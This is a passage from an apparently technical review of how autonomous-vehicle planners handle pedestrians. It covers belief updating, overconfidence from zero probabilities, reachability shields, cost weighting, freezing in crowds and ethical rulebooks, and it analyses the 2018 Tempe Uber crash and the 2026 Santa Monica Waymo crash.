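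Cars could also be made less predictable or less willing to yield. When the midblock experiment added groups of cars that signalled they would not stop, participants waited longer both at the kerb and in the middle of the road. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that sequential chicken, a game-theoretic model in which a pedestrian and a vehicle compete for the same space as they approach, can explain how people behaved around a real vehicle in a controlled test with no physical collisions.

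A car can threaten not to yield by holding its speed while it still has room to stop, as the simulated car of Hsu and colleagues did, and then brake if the pedestrian crosses anyway. Once people learn that the car always brakes, the threat no longer deters them from crossing. No operator could defend making the threat real, because the car would then occasionally hit someone.

Some of the exploitation may be desirable. Millard-Ball expects it to encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, where cars routinely give way. The harm is then mostly lost time for passengers. The exploitation becomes a safety problem if pedestrians overestimate how quickly a car can stop, or step out in front of a human driver who is not watching.

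For a planner, crosswalk chicken is a slower version of the feedback at the kerb. The probability that someone will step out depends on what this car is doing now and on what people have learned from cars they met before. Crossing rates recorded in front of human drivers could therefore underestimate how often people will cross in front of a fleet known for stopping, and engineers would have to keep measuring these rates as the fleet's reputation spreads.

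## When a pedestrian does something the model did not expect

A planner's probabilities come from a model of pedestrians that someone wrote or trained, and real pedestrians can surprise that model in different ways:

- **An unlikely event.** The model includes what the pedestrian does but gives it a low probability. For example, she stands at the kerb for ten seconds and then walks out just as the car arrives.
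- **A missing event.** The model has no place for what she does. Its pedestrians either cross or stay on the pavement, but she runs out, stops and turns back.
- **A perception error.** The sensors miss her or mistake her for something else, so the car never applies its pedestrian model to her.

A pedestrian can do something unlikely even when the planner has made no mistake. In the 46-metre example, the car holds its speed if the chance of someone stepping out is 1 in 100,000. If it passes a million such pedestrians, it will hit about ten of them, as the chosen penalties imply. The planner is wrong if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, or if its estimate rises too slowly once a pedestrian starts to move.

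### How long a belief takes to recover

Suppose the car gives a pedestrian a one-in-a-million chance of crossing, then sees her do something six times as likely if she is crossing as if she is not. The chance rises to 6 in a million, then to 36 in a million after a second such observation and 216 in a million after a third. Slowing down becomes worthwhile only above 100 in a million, so the car needs all three observations. At three observations per second this takes 1 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

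If the pedestrian starts moving when the car is 46 m from her crossing line, the car is 32 m away by the time its belief passes the threshold. To slow to 30 km/h by the 15 m point, it has to brake at 3.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².

| Starting probability | Observations needed to pass 1 in 10,000 | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.7 s | 9 m |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 1.0 s | 14 m |
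| 1 in a billion | 7 | 2.3 s | 32 m |
| Zero | No number is enough | – | – |

If the car gives one explanation of a pedestrian's behaviour a probability of exactly zero, no later evidence can raise it, because each update multiplies the old probability by how likely the new evidence is under that explanation. A car that has ruled out crossing might therefore interpret the pedestrian's steps towards the road as a walk to a parked car. If what the car has just observed is impossible under every remaining explanation, the update formula divides by zero, and the software needs another rule for what to do next.

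Engineers rarely assign zero probability to a possibility on purpose, but it is easy to do by accident. A list of possible intentions gives zero probability to any intention not on the list, and a belief made of particles gives zero probability to anything that no particle represents. Chen and colleagues used 100 particles in their main experiments on hidden pedestrians. A one-in-a-million possibility would appear in only about one of every 10,000 sets of that size.

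Perception errors can also produce a probability close to zero. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is standing in a dark stretch of road, and the planner assumes that its detector misses a person in one frame out of ten. After ten empty frames, a planner that treats the frames as independent puts the chance at about 5 in a trillion. But if the detector misses the person because of a dark coat, it will probably do so in all ten frames. The ten frames then provide about as much evidence as one, and the chance is still about 1 in 190. A planner can therefore have an accurate model of pedestrians and still be far too confident that nobody is there.

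### Broader pedestrian types and tests for odd behaviour

One way to handle events missing from the model is to add an "erratic" pedestrian who is equally likely to move in any of eight directions. Suppose the ordinary model gives someone walking along the pavement a 1 in 1,000 chance of suddenly turning towards the road, and the car initially assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that she is erratic. An erratic pedestrian is 125 times as likely to make that turn, so seeing it once raises the chance that she is erratic to 1.2%. If an erratic pedestrian has a one-in-eight chance of continuing into the road, the chance that she is erratic and does so is now about 1 in 650, and the car should slow down.

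However, after five normal steps along the pavement, the probability that the pedestrian is the erratic type falls to about 5 in a billion, and the same sudden turn would no longer bring it near the threshold. The planner therefore has to set a minimum for this probability. A minimum of 1 in 10,000 preserves the quick reaction without slowing the car for ordinary walkers, since the chance of an erratic step into the road is then only 1 in 80,000. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 1 in 8,000, and the car would slow down for everyone on the pavement.

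Letting intentions change has a similar drawback. Suppose a pedestrian who does not mean to cross has a small chance of changing her mind before each observation. With the probabilities from the earlier belief update, the car's belief that she means to cross settles at 0.8 times that chance if she keeps standing still. It stays below 1 in 10,000 only if each person at the kerb decides to cross less than once every 44 minutes on average. Many people surely change their minds more often than that, so a model with realistic switching would slow the car beside almost anyone waiting there.

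A change-point test checks for a sudden change in behaviour without counting a long quiet period as evidence against one. Suppose the car starts with a 10% belief that a pedestrian means to cross, and she then stands still for twenty observations, or about seven seconds. If the model sets no minimum for that belief and assumes that intentions cannot change, the belief falls to 1 in 100 million. She would then have to take six steps towards the kerb, lasting 2 seconds, before the belief passed the threshold again.

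The cumulative sum test, a standard method in quality control, instead keeps a running score. In its multiplicative form, each step towards the kerb multiplies the score by six and each observation of standing still multiplies it by 4/9, but the score never falls below 1. If the alarm is set at 200, three steps in a row trigger it, however long the pedestrian stood there before, which saves a second, or 14 m of travel.

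This alarm would sometimes be false. People who do not mean to cross step towards the kerb in one observation out of ten, so over ten seconds at least one bystander in 40 would set it off. If two steps were enough, nearly one in four would. On a busy street, the car would keep slowing down for people who were only shifting their weight.

A more general test raises an alarm when all of the planner's explanations make the latest observation unlikely. It can detect behaviour that nobody thought to include in the model, but it cannot predict what the pedestrian will do next. The car can then only slow down or plan for a wider range of movements until its forecasts become reliable again. The planner by Dang and colleagues did something similar when it lowered its estimate of the pedestrian's rationality.

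### Belief resets and injected hypotheses

Chen and colleagues use two methods to stop their planner from becoming overconfident. The first is the belief reset, which returns an imagined pedestrian to her hiding place while that place is still out of view. The reset cannot add a possibility that was missing from the start. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with one scenario and do not compare collision rates with and without it.

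The second method, hypothesis injection, deals with how a pedestrian moves. Before each plan, the software makes some of the imagined pedestrians suddenly speed up, reverse or freeze, while the rest follow the normal model. The planner then looks for accelerations for the vehicle that work reasonably well across the whole group. It keeps its actual belief separate from this altered group, so the injected movements affect only the plan.

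Unlike the importance sampling in IS-DESPOT, injection does not reduce the weight of the extra dangerous cases. If 30% of the simulated pedestrians behave abnormally, the planner acts as though 30% of real ones might. This exaggeration is deliberate, and the percentage sets how cautious the planner is rather than estimating how people behave.

In simulated tests of the method, a car that started at 36 km/h approached a 10 m obstacle hiding a pedestrian. The pedestrian did one of five things: hesitated, suddenly accelerated, turned back, stopped in the road or rushed out at the last moment. Each setting had 600 runs, 120 for each behaviour, and the car's initial belief that someone was there was 0.8.

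| Imagined pedestrians given abnormal movements | Collisions, all runs | Collisions, she turns back | Collisions, she suddenly accelerates | Average time, runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 21.7% | 19.2% | 8.0 s |
| 10% | 7.7% | 14.2% | 24.2% | 8.0 s |
| 30% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 8.7 s |
| 80% | 2.3% | 9.2% | 1.7% | 9.1 s |

More injection made the car safer overall and about a second slower. Most of the benefit came from pedestrians who turned back or suddenly accelerated. With only 120 runs in each of those groups, the rise from 19.2% to 24.2% could easily be due to chance. For the accelerating pedestrian, the lowest collision rate came with the longest average time, which rose from 7.7 to 10.4 s. When the pedestrian rushed out at the last moment, the car avoided her in every run even without injection, because its high starting belief had already made it slow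 down.

The test favours the method because the injected movements (speeding up, reversing and freezing) closely resemble what pedestrians do in the simulation (accelerate, turn back and stop). The results show that planning for a behaviour helps when that behaviour occurs, but they provide little evidence about behaviour the engineers did not anticipate. Injection also cannot make up for a belief that nobody is there. The car that started with a belief of zero collided in three-quarters of its runs despite using 30% injection, which probably had no effect because there were no imagined pedestrians to behave abnormally.

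For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to drive by trial and error in the same setting. It never hit the pedestrian who rushed out, but it hit the hesitant one in 59% of runs. It had learned to swerve quickly around the obstacle along nearly the same path in every encounter, and the swerve failed when the pedestrian did not move as that path required.

### Reachable sets, shields and backup brakes

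Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no absolute safety guarantee. They contrast it with reachability analysis, which replaces probabilities with physical limits on movement. A reachable set contains every place a pedestrian could reach within a given time. If she can run at up to u metres per second, she could be anywhere within u·t metres of where she is now after t seconds. A planner that uses reachability analysis permits an action only if the car can then stay clear of all those places, whatever she intends.

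This removes the problem of low probabilities, but it can make the car extremely cautious. Rearranging the earlier formula for the highest safe speed gives the gap between the side of the car and the pedestrian at which the car can always either stop or get past in time:

w ≥ u · (t + v/(2a))

Here t is the braking delay. With the usual 0.5 s delay and braking at 7 m/s², the required gaps are:

| Fastest movement the planner allows for | Gap needed at 50 km/h | Gap needed at 30 km/h |
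|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.5 m/s | 2.2 m | 1.6 m |
| Running child, 3 m/s | 4.5 m | 3.3 m |
| Sprinting, 8 m/s | 11.9 m | 8.8 m |

The 8 m/s in the last row is the top speed of the fastest pedestrians in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. On an ordinary street, people on the pavement are often within 2 m of passing cars. If the planner allowed for running children everywhere, the car would have to pass these people at little more than walking pace.

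Engineers can shrink the reachable set by assuming that pedestrians obey some rules, such as the road code in the work of Batkovic and colleagues. This lets the car drive at a useful speed, but the guarantee no longer covers anyone who breaks those rules. A reachable set also depends on correct perception. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a fixed object, it computes a reachable set that contains only the spot where she is standing.

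The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* describes a shield that overrides actions that are too risky. The shield uses a probability model of the pedestrian, so it would not account for any behaviour to which that model gives zero probability. A shield based on reachable sets does not have this weakness but intervenes more often.

The shield has to act while a safe action still exists. A car at 50 km/h that makes a decision every half-second travels 6.9 m between decisions and needs 20.7 m to stop. The shield's last chance to intervene may therefore come up to 27.6 m before the point of danger. If the planner does not account for the shield, it will approach each parked van at full speed and the shield will brake hard each time. A planner that predicts and penalises these interventions would slow down earlier and more gently.

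Emergency braking is the last backup. It does not require a model of what a pedestrian intends, and it does not make the car drive more cautiously when the road is clear. But if it uses the planner's object labels, any errors in those labels will affect it too.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 s before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

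The table gives some of the system's classifications and the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, assuming a delay of 0.5 s. The 74 m figure comes from the NTSB, and the other distances are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

| Time before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle | None | 2.0 m/s² |
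| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Not moving | 2.9 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 3.1 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | 49 m | Bicycle | Not moving | 5.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | 10.5 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 15 m/s² |

Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate, it could no longer stop before hitting the pedestrian when the system first placed her partly in its lane.

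Her crossing involved both a perception error and an event missing from the model. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software could sometimes use a person's measured speed to predict a crossing outside a crosswalk, but only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier movements. In the belief update, three observations would normally multiply the odds of crossing by 216, but a system that discards each observation before the next never multiplies them by more than six.

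The changing labels were also a warning sign. The classification alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other" from 3.8 to 2.7 s before the impact. A test for odd behaviour could have made the car slow down when an object on the road kept changing category, although it would also have reacted to many harmless objects.

When Uber's automated driving system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

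But removing the one-second pause would probably not have saved her. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and took 1.4 s to reach that. If it had started braking under those limits 1.2 s before the impact, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

The car could have slowed down earlier. She was in the road and within range of the sensors for more than five seconds, and when the radar first detected her, the car could have stopped with the same gentle braking as in the 46-metre example. The chance that someone already crossing the carriageway will keep walking is far above 1 in 10,000, so slowing down did not require a certain prediction.

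Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than 4 s before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). At that point the car was about 76 m away and needed to brake at 3 m/s², so stopping was physically realistic. But this is the company's own estimate of how its software would perform in a crash it had already studied, and it does not show how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

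Uber's revised software keeps an object's movement history when its classification changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, which the NTSB considered an extra layer of safety.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the failure of the human backup operator, who was looking at her phone, to monitor the road. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and insufficient oversight by the state.

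### Santa Monica, 2026

By Waymo's account, the car that hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026 had no trouble detecting her. The unexpected event was that she ran out from a line of stopped vehicles. Waymo has not published what probability, if any, its planner assigned to this, so it is unclear whether the model treated it as unlikely or left it out.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign outside the school. She got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind the next vehicle, a large SUV. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving past the queue in the opposite direction. NHTSA had earlier described the SUV as double-parked, which suggests a different hazard from a queue of traffic with children getting out.

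The car's speed of 17 mph was within the limit at that point, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet (12 m) before the collision. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it was probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. Assuming a 0.5 s delay and braking at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 7.4 m, so the girl probably appeared at about that distance. If the car left the zone at exactly 15 mph, it had about 5 m to gain 2 mph before she appeared. That takes an acceleration of 1.3 m/s², which is normal for a car pulling away from a stop sign.

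Here too, the car could have chosen a lower speed earlier with very little delay. By the earlier rough estimate, approaching 1 mph slower might have been enough to avoid contact, and driving past 50 m of queuing traffic at 15 mph instead of 17 takes less than a second longer. In reality, though, a slower car would also have reached the gap at a different moment.

There was reason to slow down, even though no practical speed would have guaranteed safety against a child running out of a narrow gap between vehicles. The time of day, the school and the queue of cars all made a child more likely to appear than on an ordinary street, and the car had just stopped in front of that school.

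Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that this estimate came from an earlier computer model, and that the main advantage of the new model is that it can reproduce how a human drives in the run-up to a crash. The estimate therefore mostly compares reactions after the girl appeared and does not settle the question about approach speed. A careful driver who knew the school might already have been going more slowly.

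Waymo (2026) calls the new model the Reference Driver and describes it as a benchmark for a careful, competent human. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) sets out the research behind it, which uses active inference, the same general theory of perception and action as the planner by Chen and colleagues. Applying the new model to the whole approach past the school would be a fairer test of the company's claim. The figure of under 6 mph at impact also comes from Waymo. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the approach speed but gives no impact speed.

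Both federal inquiries were still open in June 2026. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and includes how the system is meant to behave near schools when children are arriving or leaving. That part of the investigation concerns the speed the system set before it detected the girl, so faster braking alone would not resolve it.

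## Setting the costs of collision, delay and inconvenience

The 46-metre example assumed that a collision costs 10,000 units, each worth the 1.8 s that the car loses by slowing down. If a collision costs C units instead, the car should ease off when the chance of the pedestrian stepping out is above

1/(C − 5)

The ratio also affects how early the car slows. The table repeats the earlier calculation, in which the car, 46 m away, estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a pedestrian will cross, and each observation multiplies the odds by six. The last column shows the braking needed to slow to 30 km/h by the 15 m point.

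| Cost of a collision | Same cost in dollars | Slowing is right above | Where the car starts to slow | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $11 | 1 in 995 | 27 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| 10,000 units | $109 | 1 in 9,995 | 32 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 1,000,000 units | $10,900 | About 1 in a million | 41 m | 2.3 m/s² |

The dollar figures assume one person in the car and use the federal value of personal travel time, which Caltrans, California's transport department, lists as $21.80 an hour in 2024 prices.

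Raising the cost a thousandfold moves the braking point by only 14 m, because her movements raise the belief quickly. The ratio matters more when the car gets no new evidence. If the chance of someone stepping out from behind the van is 1 in 2,000, a car with the lowest ratio drives past at full speed, while cars with the other two ratios slow down.

All three ratios are low by official standards. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024 prices, equal to about 1.3 billion of these delays. Most people survive being hit at about 32 km/h, the speed in the example, but even if only one such impact in twenty were fatal, the ratio would be about 60 million before counting injuries. A car using that ratio would slow down for almost anyone near the kerb.

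The official value is meant for ranking safety improvements that prevent anticipated deaths, and Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, warns against treating it as a price for killing someone. Goodall suggests that the cost of a death should rise more steeply as the death becomes more certain.

Researchers often set these costs by trial and error. Schratter and colleagues describe finding good values as challenging, and found that different settings of the same planner produced anything from a car that never needed its emergency brakes to one that always did. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), the simulated collision rate ranged from 11.2% to 23.5% when only the weights on collisions, speed and reaching the goal were changed.

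Some published penalties would be hard to defend on a real street. In the zebra-crossing model by Wang and colleagues, the simulated driver loses 40 points for a collision and 30 for failing to yield, so failing to yield is penalised three-quarters as heavily as hitting someone. Those penalties may be reasonable for reproducing human driving, which was the aim, but they would be strange priorities for an autonomous car.

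### When caution stops the car altogether

A high ratio of collision cost to delay cost can stop a car from moving through a crowd. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

A short horizon makes freezing more likely. Suppose the car has stopped, and its plan covers the next 5 s and assigns no final cost to the rest of the journey. Standing still for the whole plan costs 5/1.8 = 2.8 units, however long the car has already waited. At a ratio of 10,000, the car stays stopped if moving off carries more than a 1 in 3,600 chance of hitting someone. At a ratio of a million, the limit is 1 in 360,000. If the crowd doesn't thin out, the car gets the same result each time it replans and never moves off.

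Engineers could increase the penalty for waiting, but too large a penalty can make a collision worth risking. The service robot in *TASC* (2026) loses 50 points for hitting a pedestrian and 50 for running out of time. Under those penalties alone, a robot that is about to run out of time would lose no more by hitting someone than by waiting. The training method reduces this problem by adding an estimate of later rewards at a timeout. By contrast, the crosswalk model in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* has a penalty of 1 for a collision and none for failing to cross within 20 s.

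Making the collision penalty depend on impact speed also helps. A flat penalty treats brushing against someone at 2 km/h the same as hitting them at 50 km/h. If the penalty grows with the square of speed, it is 625 times smaller for the slower contact, which favours creeping forward. *BAP-SRL* (2026), a planner for junctions, multiplies the probability of each collision by a harm estimate based on the speeds and masses involved.

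*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze because cautious forecasts for many people together cover every route, and that even perfect individual forecasts fail if the planner has no model of cooperation. A planner that treats everyone's path as fixed may find no gap. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from places where it is likely to get stuck, but is aimed at crowds of up to one person per square metre. Beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to avoid unless people cooperate.

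A Dec-MDP assumes that pedestrians will cooperate with the car. *PORCA*, whose simulated vehicle edged forward until people moved aside, assumes this to a lesser extent. A car that plans this way depends on people making room, which is much safer at walking pace than at 30 km/h.

### A weighted sum, a hard limit or ranked rules

In the examples so far, the vehicle chooses the action with the lowest weighted sum of costs. Any risk is then acceptable if it saves enough time. *COSMIK-MPPI* (2026), a controller for robots working close to people, avoids adding a collision penalty because the result depends so strongly on its weight. Instead, a simulated movement that comes too close to a person loses the reward it would have earned afterwards.

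A hard limit, or chance constraint, separates safety from the other costs:

minimise delay and discomfort, subject to P(collision) ≤ δ

A planner with ranked rules compares actions on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. The three methods can lead to different choices even in the 46-metre example.

| Chance of her stepping out | Weighted sum, collision costs 10,000 | Hard limit of 1 in 1,000 | Ranked rules, collisions first |
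|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down |
| 1 in 5,000 | Slow down | Hold speed | Slow down |
| 1 in 100,000 | Hold speed | Hold speed | Slow down |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 would give the same answers as the weighted sum here, but only because the delay is always the same. If slowing down held up ten people instead of one, the weighted threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,000, while the limit would not change. A weighted sum therefore exposes a pedestrian to more risk when there is a queue behind the car, and people may reasonably disagree about which method is better.

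A hard limit on collision risk does not make the planner reduce a risk that is already below the limit. Small risks also add up. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians, each with a collision risk just under 1 in 1,000, will hit about one of them on average. If no available action meets the limit, the planner needs another rule for choosing an action.

Strict ranking has the opposite fault, because the smallest difference in collision risk outweighs any delay. It can also produce dangerous driving. Goodall gives the example of a car whose first rule is to avoid hitting people and whose second is to avoid hitting other vehicles. If a crash with another vehicle is likely, the car might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding contact, even though braking would make the collision much milder.

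### Four ways to pass a group on the pavement

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, combines the three methods. In a rulebook, one rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or they can be impossible to compare. Each rule also has a way of measuring risk, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold. The score for a rule is

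max(risk − threshold, 0)

so all actions below the threshold tie, and lower-ranked rules can decide between them. A weighted sum corresponds to rules of equal rank, and a hard limit corresponds to a top rule about collision probability with performance below it.

In the worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a group of people on the pavement 25 m ahead. There are four possibilities:

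- Nobody enters the road, whatever the car does (98%).
- Someone enters regardless of the car (0.1%).
- Someone enters if the car slows at all (0.9%).
- Someone enters only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² (1%).

Avoiding pedestrians is the highest priority, followed by staying in lane. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come after these, and neither takes priority over the other. The harm of a collision is measured as the square of the impact speed.

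| Action | Chance of hitting someone | Harm if it does | Expected harm | Cost under other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping 1 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as holding speed does, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. The collision would be slightly less severe, but the expected harm is still nearly eight times as high.

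Each of the four actions is best under some settings. With a collision limit of 0.1%, holding speed is best. With a stricter limit, the car moves sideways if the lane rule allows a 1 m departure, and otherwise brakes to a stop. Slowing gently is best if the planner considers only the worst case, allows a harm of 175 but not 225, and must keep the car in its lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no choice is universally best. The rulebook lets people trace which priority led to an action, but someone still has to choose the thresholds. The 0.1% limit is very loose for a real street, since a car passing 100 such groups a day at that risk would hit someone about every ten days.

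The result for gentle slowing also depends on treating each action as a fixed trajectory, in which the car keeps slowing at 1 m/s² even after someone has stepped out. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, a car at 54 km/h stops in 23.6 m, so it could avoid a person who stepped out when it was 25 m away. If the plan included this harder braking, slowing gently might well be safer than holding speed. The result for the full stop is optimistic because it assumes the car brakes without delay. Braking at 4.5 m/s² then takes exactly 25 m, and a half-second delay would leave the car travelling at about 30 km/h when it reached the group.

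Moving sideways looks harmless in the example because there is no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn mentions the real incident behind the example, in which a Tesla in Romania hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen onto the road.

### Planning earlier and the trolley problem

Much public discussion of autonomous cars concerns the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one other person. In the car version, the software must choose between hitting a child and killing its own passenger. Goodall accepts that such cases are useful for testing ethical theories but objects that they offer only two options, both with certain outcomes. Real driving decisions involve many options and uncertain outcomes. How much room to leave a pedestrian and where to position the car in the lane are also ethical choices, because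 software repeats them over millions of kilometres and even a slight imbalance in risk eventually leads to a difference in crashes.

Goodall instead proposes multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability. In one illustration from a Google patent, a car is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, giving a risk of 1. Losing the camera's current view has a cost of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives 1. Goodall stresses that these numbers are only examples, but they are at least easy to inspect and change.

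Pre-collision planning strengthens this argument, because at 46 m the car is still choosing between a short delay and a small risk, not between ways to crash. But planning earlier does not remove every forced choice. Some of the small risks the car accepts will eventually lead to such a choice, and failed brakes or another driver's mistake can also force one.

de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, specify what a car should do in those remaining cases. An ordinary finite-horizon MDP drives the car until every available action leads to a collision. One of three policies then takes over:

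- The contractarian policy starts from the action that spreads expected harm most evenly, then reduces the largest harm as long as nobody else becomes worse off.
- The utilitarian policy minimises total expected harm.
- The egalitarian policy also minimises harm, but gives more weight to harm that is unevenly distributed.

In the simulated dilemma, two pedestrians step out while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. All three policies hit a pedestrian, at about 4, 3.1 and 4.5 m/s. The egalitarian policy performed worst and sped up before the impact.

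The same experiments also support planning further ahead. In one run without a built-in dilemma, the car looked 2 s ahead, began to pass the pedestrians, and hit a wall. Adding one more step to the plan gave it a safe path, but increased the computing time from 60 s to 802 s. To create the dilemma, de Moura and colleagues had to move the oncoming vehicle abruptly in a single time step. This is a fair way to test the policies, but it does not show how often a car that plans well would need them.

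Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a more flexible scheme. It gives each person a claim to safety, which grows with the injury they might suffer, and a "valence", a ranking based on what society finds acceptable. A moral profile then settles conflicts between passengers and others. Under the altruist profile, the vehicle protects the highest-ranked person unless the passengers risk severe injury. Under the egoist profile, it protects the passengers unless someone ranked higher risks severe injury.

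In one example, the car must hit a pedestrian, a wall or an oncoming car. An impact counts as severe above 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.8 m/s for a frontal vehicle crash.

| | Car at 54 km/h | Car at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed change if it hits the pedestrian | 14.1 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| Speed change if it hits the wall | 14.2 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| Speed change if it hits the oncoming car | 23.1 m/s | 14.9 m/s |
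| Altruist profile chooses | Pedestrian | Wall |
| Egoist profile chooses | Wall | Pedestrian |

Halving the speed reversed both choices and brought both chosen impacts below the threshold for severe injury, which was not possible under either profile at the higher speed. The approach speed therefore mattered more than the moral profile, although engineers would still need a rule for the choice that remained.

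Another problem is that the valences in the example rank people partly by age, but the German ethics commission that Evans and colleagues cite forbids distinctions based on personal features.

The main disagreement is about whether ordinary driving needs special ethical rules. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans and colleagues argue that a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for example by slowing down near cyclists, and needs such rules only when claims conflict. Goodall describes a car that keeps further from a truck on one side and closer to a small car on the other, which shifts risk between their drivers without asking either. The 46-metre example supports Goodall, since the threshold for slowing trades a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's time long before a crash is unavoidable. But a risk calculation doesn't settle whether that trade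 is fair. Goodall draws on questions by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it and had any say in it. Pedestrians mostly don't benefit from a passing robotaxi or have a say in the risk it poses to them.

### Who pays for caution

Delay affects passengers most directly. With the settings Schratter and colleagues chose, their planner averaged 30 km/h across the test scenes, against a target of 50 km/h, although in some scenes the car had to give way to someone. Passengers also lose time when pedestrians play crosswalk chicken.

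When an autonomous vehicle slows for a pedestrian, drivers behind it lose time too, and hard braking puts them at risk of a rear-end crash. A planner that counts only its own passenger's delay ignores both. Guidance from USDOT (2024) treats delay to other vehicles in congested traffic as a cost that travellers are unlikely to consider when deciding where and when to travel. *Vehicle-Dynamics-Aware Motion Planning for Pothole-Hazard Mitigation* (2026) includes a penalty for rear-end risk based on time to collision with the vehicle behind. A planner for driving around pedestrians could use the same penalty, which would favour slowing early and gently over braking late.

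A car can also save its passengers time by making pedestrians wait, as Hsu and colleagues' car did when it held its speed to go first. Caltrans notes that federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting for public transport. If the same doubling applied to pedestrians waiting at the kerb, a five-second wait would cost a pedestrian about 6 cents, compared with 3 cents for one passenger. In the one-step example, where the two good plans tied, that difference would be enough to make the car yield. The combined time of passengers on a full bus might outweigh the pedestrian's, while an empty robotaxi has no passenger time to consider.

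## Comparison with reactive braking and rule-based driving

Planning ahead makes trips longer and the car's software harder to check, so it is worth using only where it outperforms the two simpler methods cars already use, emergency braking and hand-written rules. Several studies have compared planners with these methods, though often with a weak version of one or the other.

### How emergency braking decides

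An automatic emergency brake predicts where the car and the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and brakes if their paths meet and little time remains. Schratter and colleagues' version first calculates what share of the pedestrian's possible future positions would overlap with the car. If that share is above one half, it divides the time the car needs for braking by the time to collision, and orders a full stop when the ratio exceeds 0.99.

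Assuming the brakes reach 10 m/s² after 0.2 s, a car at 50 km/h stops in 12.4 m. At constant speed it would cover that distance in 0.9 s, so the system brakes at almost the last moment when the car can still stop in time.

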